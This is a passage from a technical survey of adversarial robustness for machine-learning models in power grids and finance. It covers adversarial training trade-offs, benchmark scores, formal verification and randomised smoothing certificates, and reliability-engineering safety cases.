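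Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenges that conclusion with a tool, tested on 24 defences, that automates some of the work. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard. A fixed test makes scores comparable, but if a defence happens to make those four attacks fail while remaining vulnerable to others, its score will overstate its robustness.

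Some grid studies have repeated the older mistake, including the test of the network that cleaned voltage records. A tester can show that a defence fails by finding one way past it, but ruling out every way past it takes a mathematical guarantee.

### The current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table's last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

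| Task and perturbation limit | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, perturbed | Best ordinary model, clean | Average clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

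Clean accuracy in the first row is up from 87.3% in 2017, and robust accuracy is up nearly 30 points from 45.8%. But a model with 93.6% clean accuracy still makes about thirteen times as many errors on ordinary photographs as one with 99.5%. The third row suggests that the loss of clean accuracy grows with the difficulty of the task, since CIFAR-100 has similar pictures but a hundred classes.

The averages are approximate. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of the same design and used a closely related one instead. With exact matches only, the average gap between robust and ordinary networks on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. About a quarter of the robust models for the first and third tasks also trained on extra data. That data would probably have helped ordinary networks too, so the true gap may be larger.

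The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it has. Each input contains one strong feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features that each lean only slightly towards the correct label. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But shifting each weak feature by twice its lean, in the opposite direction, makes them look exactly as they would if the other label were correct. With 3,900 weak features, this shift is only about 0.1 standard deviations per feature.

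In 5 of every 100 ordinary cases, the strong feature points to the wrong label while the weak ones, taken together, point to the right one. A model with 99% clean accuracy can afford only one error in 100, so it has to side with the weak features in at least four of those five cases. Under the perturbation, the weak features always point the wrong way, and the strong feature disagrees with them in 95 cases out of 100. These disagreements look the same to the model as the earlier ones, so it sides with the strong feature in at most one in five of them and gets at most 19 cases right. In general,

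$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error rate},$$

where *p* is how often the strong feature is right. A model with 96% clean accuracy could reach at most 76% robust accuracy. One that used only the strong feature would score 95% on both.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this task doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The perturbation can change an input so that the other label really is more likely, and the model is then right to change its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues from real image sets that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". Images of different classes are usually far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, so current training methods would be the cause of the trade-off.

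The second argument is convincing for photographs but less so for grid stability. No model can be robust on two inputs with different labels if they lie within 2ε of each other. Few pictures are halfway between a horse and a truck, but a grid can move gradually from just stable to just unstable. Near the stability limit, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and it grows with ε.

With little training data, adversarial training can instead improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found this, especially on handwritten digits, but the gain shrank as they added examples and eventually became a loss. Unstable disturbances and loan defaults are rare, so some grid and credit models may have few enough examples to benefit, but only a test on the actual data can show this.

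*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced a method called TRADES that lets the designer choose the balance. It minimises

$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs, and the second penalises answers that change under perturbation. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

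| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increases gain far more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost than the last ones do. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2, while going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only about 0.4. On handwritten digits, with a smaller limit than the one Mądry and colleagues used, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task, and we can't predict it for a voltage or credit model from image results.

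### What a lost percentage point means in a control room

Suppose that 1 disturbance in 1,000 makes a grid unstable, and that a classifier catches every unstable case but raises a false alarm in 1% of the stable ones. Out of 100,000 disturbances, 100 make the grid unstable and 99,900 don't. The classifier is 99% accurate, but it gives 999 false alarms and 100 real ones, or about ten false alarms for each real one.

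On this grid, each extra percentage point of false alarms adds ten false alarms for every real instability. Adversarial training raised the New England voltage classifier's error rate on clean inputs from about 0.5% to 1.4%. If all the added errors were false alarms, there would be nine more for every real instability. A 7.6-point loss of clean accuracy, the average on CIFAR-10, would add 76. Staff would soon stop believing the alarms, and an automatic system would disconnect customers unnecessarily.

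Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much each error costs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Suppose an ordinary network gets every perturbed input wrong, so that the hardened one gains 45.8 points there. If *q* is the share of inputs that someone has perturbed and all errors cost the same, hardening breaks even when

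$$45.8\,q = 7.9\,(1-q),$$

which gives *q* = 15%. No plausible grid or bank faces attacks on one input in seven. But if an error under attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, because the attacker chooses the worst moment, the break-even share is about one input in 5,800. Adversarial training therefore makes most sense where a single wrong output could be disastrous and ordinary errors are cheap to correct.

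### Training for too long

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that extra adversarial training can harm performance on new data, which extra training rarely does in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on perturbed test photographs fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the loss on perturbed training photographs kept falling. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

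The network was overfitting, meaning it was learning details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. This differs from the failure with one-step perturbations, where the network learned to recognise the search method. Rice and colleagues saw overfitting with several training methods and two measures of perturbation size, so it seems to be a general problem with adversarial training.

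The best remedy they found was to stop training early. This gave the basic method of Mądry and colleagues a robust error rate of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from choosing a good moment to stop. The comparison makes both methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the test data to choose when to stop.

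An engineer would need separate, new validation data to decide when to stop training. If the data contain near-copies of the training records, as in the shuffled half-second windows that Hoque and colleagues examined, robust error will seem to keep falling while the model gets worse. Rare events make this harder, since a validation set with only 20 unstable cases can't reliably show a rise of a few percentage points in robust error.

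### Changes of another kind or size

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of changes used in training. The digit-recognition network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that limit. A grid model trained for reading errors of up to 0.02 p.u. might likewise fail abruptly at 0.03, so tests should go well beyond the training limit.

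Protection against one measure of size also carries over only partly to another. The digit network resisted perturbations limited by Euclidean length fairly well, but Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that such protection is limited. The two CIFAR-10 limits on RobustBench show why, since each allows changes that the other forbids. A limit of 8/255 on each value allows all 3,072 values to change at once, giving a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the other limit of 0.5. That Euclidean limit, however, lets a single value change by 0.5, about 16 times what the first limit allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench under several measures and reports worst-case failures that a single-measure test would miss.

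The same problem arises with sensors. Training a network on small changes to every voltage does not expose it to ordinary faults such as a single meter reading zero, readings arriving late, or two channels being swapped. Engineers can add these faults to the training data, but each addition enlarges the set of changes the model must withstand and may further reduce its accuracy on clean data.

### Diminishing returns from scale

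Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training examples. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments (β here is unrelated to the weight in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and data grow, but *E* stays the same.

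The formula helped at first by showing that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous best, which had 267 million. The largest run used 500 million training images, most of them artificial, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy. The current leader has the same network design and scores less than 2 percentage points higher.

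Scaling up adversarial training further looks hopeless. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times the computation used for the study's best network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates so far that it could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even if it were a thousand times too high, scaling would still leave human performance out of reach.

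Human accuracy on the perturbed photographs averaged only 90.5%, assuming that people would recognise all those the best network classified correctly. The estimate comes from three members of the research team, who looked at the 2,629 photographs that had fooled the network. The team judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their labels, because the perturbation had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like something else. Excluding them raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small and the judges weren't independent, but it shows that some of the remaining failures occur because the test allows perturbations that are too large. A test that allows voltage changes of 0.2 p.u. may have the same flaw.

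### Physical limits on a grid

Grid engineers have an advantage over image researchers because the laws of power flow rule out many input changes, and the inner "max" has to cover only changes that could occur. In the earlier example with two neighbouring voltage sensors, changes of 0.001 p.u. lowered the classifier's score from 2 to 0. If other meters fix the difference between the two readings to within 0.0001 p.u., changes within the same limit on each reading can lower the score only to 1.85. The model can then keep a useful feature that adversarial training would otherwise remove. This works only if the other meters are sound.

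Donti, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, put the grid's physics inside the min-max problem. The adjustable numbers were the generators' power and voltage settings rather than a neural network's weights, and the "attack" was a set of equipment outages. They wanted a plan that went beyond N-1 security and could withstand three losses at once. Their realistic grid model had 4,622 nodes and 6,133 possible single outages, which makes more than 38 billion combinations of three.

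Checking each combination would take far too long, so they allowed partial outages. Let *y*ⱼ be 0 if item *j* works normally, 1 if it is out, and something in between if it has lost part of its capacity. The problem is then

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{\,0 \le y_j \le 1,\ \sum_j y_j \le 3}\ \text{cost}(x, y),$$

where *x* stands for the generator settings, and the cost includes both the expense of generation and any failure to satisfy the power-flow equations. Because *y* can change gradually, a search can follow slopes towards the worst combination instead of trying them all. At each step, the method also calculates how operators would readjust the generators after the outage. It then moves the settings slightly to withstand the worst case it has found, and repeats.

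The calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop. Donti and colleagues compared the result with a plan that ignored outages and one that allowed for single outages. The table shows in how many cases each plan violated the grid's limits.

| Outages at once | Cases tested | Plan ignoring outages | Plan for single outages | Min-max plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| Two | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
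| Three | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

For triple outages, the min-max plan cut violations by 73% compared with the plan that ignored outages, but 191 of its 1,122 violations did not occur under that other plan. The tests covered about 0.001% of all possible triples, chosen at random, so they could easily have missed a rare but severe combination. The search offers no guarantee either. Still, the method found a better plan than the alternatives for a problem that operators usually consider too large to solve. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) cites a later paper on planning under uncertainty that continues this line of work.

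Engineers can also use a physical model to simulate more unstable cases for training, and the simulation provides the correct labels. The extra data will be only as good as the simulator, but image researchers also relied on artificial images for their best results.

### Weak signals in markets

A market has no equivalent of the power-flow equations. Exchange rules and the cost of trading limit what someone can do to an order book, but they don't determine what tomorrow's price should be. A simulator that generated extra price histories would have to predict how traders react to one another, which is much of what the model is supposed to learn.

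Adversarial training faces a more basic difficulty when signals are weak. In the earlier linear model with 3,900 equally weighted inputs, each signal is about 3.7% of the noise's standard deviation σ if the model is right 99% of the time, but only about 0.08% of σ if it is right 52% of the time. An attacker can reverse every signal if the perturbation limit is larger than the signal. For the weaker model, a limit of 0.1% of σ is enough, and no model can then do better under the min-max objective than one that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer. Adversarial training would therefore remove the vulnerability, but the model would no longer provide a useful forecast.

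Real price models are not this simple, but the retrained models of Nehemya and colleagues moved in the same direction, losing about 10 points of clean accuracy for a modest gain in robustness. Noisy labels add to the problem because a price may rise for reasons unrelated to the input, and adversarial training then teaches the model to predict that accidental rise for every input near the example. With a limited price history, this probably worsens the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

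Markets also change. A pattern that held last year may vanish once other traders notice it, so firms retrain often, and adversarial training adds computation each time. Grids change too, as PJM's did during the pandemic, but the physical laws that connect voltages and currents stay the same. Trading firms have no comparably stable laws to rely on, and they have to measure robust accuracy again after every retraining because the old score applies only to the previous model.

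## Proving that a model is stable within a stated range

Finding an adversarial example proves that a model can fail, but one may still exist when a search finds nothing. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of a handwritten 8. They let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ran a 200-step search with ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image from that search as an 8, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that it classified as a 2.

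A certificate proves that no perturbation within the limit can cause a failure, including untested perturbations. The share of inputs that a model gets right with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the share it still gets right after a search for adversarial examples is an upper bound.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get a certificate. It replaces each input with the range of values that the input could take, then calculates the range of each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron reads two voltages, *x*₁ = 1.00 and *x*₂ = 0.98 p.u., and calculates

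$$A = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9.$$

With these readings, *A* is 0.14. If each reading can change by up to 0.01, *A* falls furthest when *x*₁ drops by 0.01 and *x*₂ rises by 0.01, which lowers it by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. *A* therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.19. Every value in this range is positive, so the neuron's ReLU leaves *A* unchanged.

These bounds are exact for one neuron but become too wide when several neurons share the same inputs. Suppose a second neuron calculates *B* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.92, which lies between 0.07 and 0.13, and the network outputs "stable" when *A* − *B* is above zero. From the two ranges alone, *A* − *B* could be as low as 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04, so there is no certificate. But *A* is lowest when *x*₁ is low and *B* is highest when *x*₁ is high, so these two extremes can't occur together. Subtracting the formula for *B* from the formula for *A* gives *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.02,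 which never falls below 0.02 in this range. The output stays "stable" for any limit on the input change below 0.02 p.u., but interval bounds can certify this only for limits below 0.005 p.u.

Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, so Gowal and colleagues could use them at every training step. Training this way made the bounds much tighter. On CIFAR-10, they certified 32.0% of the test photographs against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

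### How exact verifiers refine the bounds

When a conservative verifier like this one cannot certify an input, it gives no answer, whereas an exact verifier, given enough time, will either certify the input or produce an adversarial example.

Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs, as the subtraction did above. This gives exact results only when it is clear whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. With a limit of 0.03 p.u., *A* could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.29, so its ReLU could do either. An exact verifier checks the two cases separately, which is easy because the small network is linear in each. It would find an adversarial example at readings of 0.97 and 1.01, where *A* becomes zero, *B* is 0.01, and the score is −0.01.

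Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so twenty can give about a million cases and fifty about 10¹⁵. Verifiers avoid most of this work with a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds on the score for each group of cases and discard any group in which the score can't change sign. But a larger network has more neurons, and a larger perturbation limit leaves more of them undecided, so the number of remaining cases can still grow exponentially.

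Splitting the input ranges instead works well when there are only a few inputs. If the verifier splits each of the two voltage ranges in the example into four parts, interval bounds are tight enough to certify all 16 combinations. Doing the same with 3,900 inputs would produce about 10²³⁴⁸ combinations.

### Results of the 2026 verification contest

Developers of verifiers compete every year at VNN-COMP. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code,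 solved 3,108.

Some verification problems that were once hard are now routine. One benchmark uses small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Some of its 186 problems originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The contest also has a power-flow benchmark, whose networks predict the cheapest way to run a grid's generators from the demand at each bus. A verifier must prove that, for any demand within a small range, the prediction breaks no limit on power balance, line loading, generator output or voltage by more than a set tolerance. Of the 69 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 62 and refuted 6, up from 58 and 5 in 2025. A deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds but never splits a problem into cases proved only 17, so most of the proofs needed that splitting.

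The designers had chosen the ranges and tolerances so that a simple search would find no violations, so the six refuted properties are failures that this search missed. The 62 proofs are weaker than they sound because the tolerance allows some violation and the changes in demand don't exactly follow physical laws. The networks have at most 402 inputs, about a tenth as many as the New England voltage classifier.

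Network size can still make verification difficult. One team gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with a limit of 2/255 on input changes. For one network, it certified 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, for a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network might be more robust, but the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results, even though its timeouts alone used about 17 days of computing. At a limit of 8/255, the extra width made almost no difference to the number of timeouts.

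Making a network certifiable also greatly reduces its accuracy. The better of the two networks at 8/255, trained specifically to be easy to certify, classified 57.2% of clean photographs correctly and had certificates for 35.5%, only slightly more than the 32.0% achieved in 2018. The leading adversarially trained network classifies about three-quarters of perturbed photographs correctly, but without a guarantee.

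### Errors in the proofs

A verifier can itself have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong. Of the 1,135 such answers, 955 came from a single unfinished tool, whose developer blames a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

False proofs can also go unnoticed. On one benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A false proof on this one was unlikely to be caught, because the designers had already removed most of the photographs with known adversarial examples.

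A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every result. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), some counterexamples broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 the competition's organisers tested every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdicts repeatable but can't show whether they would hold on another machine. The organisers would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

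### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem of size by treating the classifier as a sealed box. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives the more common one with probability *p*. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

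$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change the answer.

The proof considers the least favourable classifier that fits the known value of *p*. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The classifier that loses the most votes from this move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to it, and its share of votes for the original label falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

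where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The share stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below *R*. Every other classifier with the same *p* keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

Ford and colleagues applied the same formula to ordinary networks, where it gives only an estimate. The formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, but not for the original network used alone. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it also covers decision trees, which many grid tools use.

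On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs for perturbations of length 0.5, using a classifier with a clean accuracy of 67%. At length 3.0, the certified share fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%.

The radius can be very small in practical terms. Suppose a voltage classifier has 3,900 inputs, the noise has σ = 0.05 p.u., and 99% of noisy copies get the label "stable". Then *R* = 0.05 × 2.326, or about 0.116. The table shows how large a change the certificate allows if several readings change equally.

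| Readings that change | Largest change to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.116 p.u. |
| 100 (one bus for a full second) | 0.012 p.u. |
| 3,900 (every bus for a full second) | 0.0019 p.u. |

If a calibration fault raised every reading by 0.01 p.u., the perturbation would have a length of 0.62, more than five times the certified radius. The perturbations of 0.2 p.u. in the voltage study by Song and colleagues can have a length of 12.5, more than a hundred times the radius. Certifying stability against perturbations of that length with *p* = 0.99 would require noise of about 5.4 p.u., which would obscure voltages that normally lie between 0.9 and 1.1 p.u.

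Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. If all the noisy copies get the same label and the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, 100 copies give a radius of 0.075 in this example. A thousand copies raise it to 0.123, and 100,000 raise it only to 0.19. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the long running time the method's main weakness. A control room that has a second or two to act on a voltage problem could probably run a small network a thousand times, but perhaps not a large one.

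Weak signals make the radius even smaller. If 55% of noisy copies predict that a share price will rise, *R* is only 0.13σ. Spread over the 6,000 inputs of the order-book models, that is less than 0.002σ each. Just establishing that "rise" is the majority answer, with the same confidence, would also take roughly a thousand runs. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing from classifiers to forecasts, again for perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

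### Guarantees for grid and credit models

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) presents what it describes as the first framework for formal guarantees on neural networks in power systems. For classifiers that label a grid secure or insecure, the method either finds an adversarial example or proves that a region of inputs contains none.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability analysis, robustness verification, and mitigation strategy*, studied short-term voltage stability, the same problem the New England classifier addresses. They proposed an index to measure a model's robustness and used adversarial training to increase it. Despite the word "verification" in the title, the index is empirical, so it can help an engineer compare two models but can't rule out an adversarial example. Ren and Xu came closer to a certificate in separate work on transient stability, which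 is whether generators stay synchronised after a disturbance. Zhang and colleagues report that they adapted theoretical bounds on robustness to models with and without usable gradients.

Computation still limits what more recent stability work can prove. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal verification for small grids but only empirical checks for medium-sized ones, because the computation grows too quickly. It argues that success on both makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids "almost assured". That expectation is reasonable because the same networks are used for every grid, but the guarantee remains unproven.

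The strongest recent result for grids is in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, where Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated during training the worst violation of the grid's limits that a network could produce, and penalised the network for it. On grids of 57 to 793 buses, they then bounded the worst violation of every operating limit across the whole permitted range of demand, which they say is a first for models of large grids. They report that their training made the worst violations substantially smaller than those of ordinary networks. Where the bound still allows a violation, an operator would know how large it could be but would need another program to correct it.

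The need for a proof also affected the design. A network that predicts only generator settings leaves the rest to a conventional solver, which guarantees that supply and demand balance. But the solver works by repeated approximation, and standard verifiers can't calculate bounds through it. Giraud and colleagues therefore also used a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. Simple formulas then give everything else. Because of the network's small errors, the predicted voltages may imply a slightly different demand from the real one. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system, which is 100 MW on a grid carrying 10,000 MW.

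A guarantee that covers every demand in the range also does not protect against false demand readings. If someone reports 900 MW at a place that uses 1,000 MW, the model may produce a plan that satisfies every limit at 900 MW but overloads a line at 1,000 MW.

There are far fewer results for finance. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) tested networks built from simple logic gates, which should be easier to verify than ordinary ones. On German Credit, a small standard set of loan applications, verification finished within the eight-hour limit for only one model, which had 150 gates per layer. At higher perturbation limits, it finished for some larger models, perhaps because counterexamples are easier to find there. Comparable guarantees for trading models are hard to find, and the weak-signal example suggests that smoothing wouldn't give useful ones.

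### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same within the stated range, even if that answer is wrong. A classifier that labels every grid "stable" would qualify for a certificate at any perturbation limit, yet it would miss every instability. A certificate for one of the instabilities that the New England classifier missed would only make the mistake look more trustworthy. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified inputs that the model also classifies correctly, but that requires knowing the correct label, which a control room doesn't have when the alarm should sound.

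People choose the limit. One that is too small leaves out ordinary instrument errors, as in the smoothing example, while one that is too large includes changes that should alter the answer, so the certificate guarantees that the model will get those cases wrong. A guarantee also covers only some types of change. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing as a guarantee against additive perturbations. Swapping two sensor channels or delaying the data by half a second can change thousands of numbers by far more than any certified radius.

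Most certificates also apply to only one input at a time. Certifying 98% of last year's test records is weak evidence that the model will be stable on a record from next winter, when lines may be out of service and demand may follow a new pattern. A system with enough time can calculate a certificate for each new input, but that certificate can be valid even if the input is far outside the operating domain, where the model's answer is little better than a guess.

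Finally, a model can stay within its certified bounds while the system around it fails. A certificate for the mutual fund's selling program in May 2010 would not have covered how few buyers were left. Some proofs cover more than a single output. In the 2026 contest, two tools settled all 80 problems about whether a learned controller keeps a small simulated drone stable, proving 68 and refuting 12. But that system has only six inputs, and its designers had replaced the physics of flight with a neural network trained to imitate it. The 68 proofs therefore hold for a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

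## What reliability engineering requires before deployment

A certificate covers one model's output, but a utility or a bank has to decide whether a whole system, including its instruments, backup equipment and staff, is safe enough to switch on. Reliability engineers start by asking what accidents could happen, how often people would tolerate them, and what evidence would show that the system stays below that rate. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticize the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

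### From a hazard to a target

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as operators believing the grid could survive the loss of any line when it could not. A faulty meter can cause this hazard even if the model is perfect. A wrong answer from the model is not itself a hazard, because it may do no damage.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) describes how to derive a requirement for a learned component from the system's hazards. A team of experts goes through each function of the system with guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no". For automatic load shedding, the team would ask what happens if the controller disconnects too many customers, too few or none. It then draws a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that lead to an accident. Failure probabilities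 multiply if an accident needs two independent failures, and roughly add if either failure is enough. The team can therefore work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a limit on each component's failure probability.

Suppose people would accept one wrongful mass disconnection in 100 years, and the controller makes 50 decisions a year. If no other safeguard can stop a wrong decision, at most 1 decision in 5,000 may be wrong. If an independent interlock blocks 90% of wrong decisions, up to 1 in 500 of the controller's decisions may be wrong.

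The tolerable rate is a social choice, and Dong and colleagues list several ways of making it. Under a principle from British law, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing any further reduction against its cost and effort. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learned systems, Dong and colleagues favour a comparison with average human performance. In a control room, that would mean comparing the model with operators who use today's tools, and the utility would first have to find out how often those operators make mistakes.

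A failure rate also means little without an operating domain. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases in a normal summer may be useless in an ice storm. For a grid model, the domain should specify which lines may be out of service, how high demand and solar output may go, and which sensors must be working. It should also cover what happens when the grid leaves the domain, since a neural network will normally keep producing outputs outside it.

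### The safety case

Engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, which Dong and colleagues define as a "compelling, comprehensive, defensible, and valid justification" that a system is safe for a given use in a defined environment. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as the one in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that the system will, within its defined scope, achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Arguments then divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, such an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and objective data support the evidence, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

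The claim should also name the exact model version, who can overrule it, and which changes would require a new assessment, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends. The paper also warns against pooling evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Ten good test reports from a simulator are little better than one if the simulator misrepresents how motors behave after a fault.

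Learned models fit badly into this scheme. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the scheme requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The most important claims must therefore rest on other parts of the system, which engineers do understand.

### How long a failure-free test has to run

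Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To rule out a rate of λ or worse with 95% confidence, testers need a run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Showing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

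One failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, meets only the lowest of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. Each level limits failures per demand for equipment that acts only when called on, and failures per hour for equipment that works continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculated how much failure-free experience is needed for 95% confidence that each limit is met.

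| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Failures per hour | Failure-free time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | under 1 in 10 | 30 | under 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | under 1 in 100 | 300 | under 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | under 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | under 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

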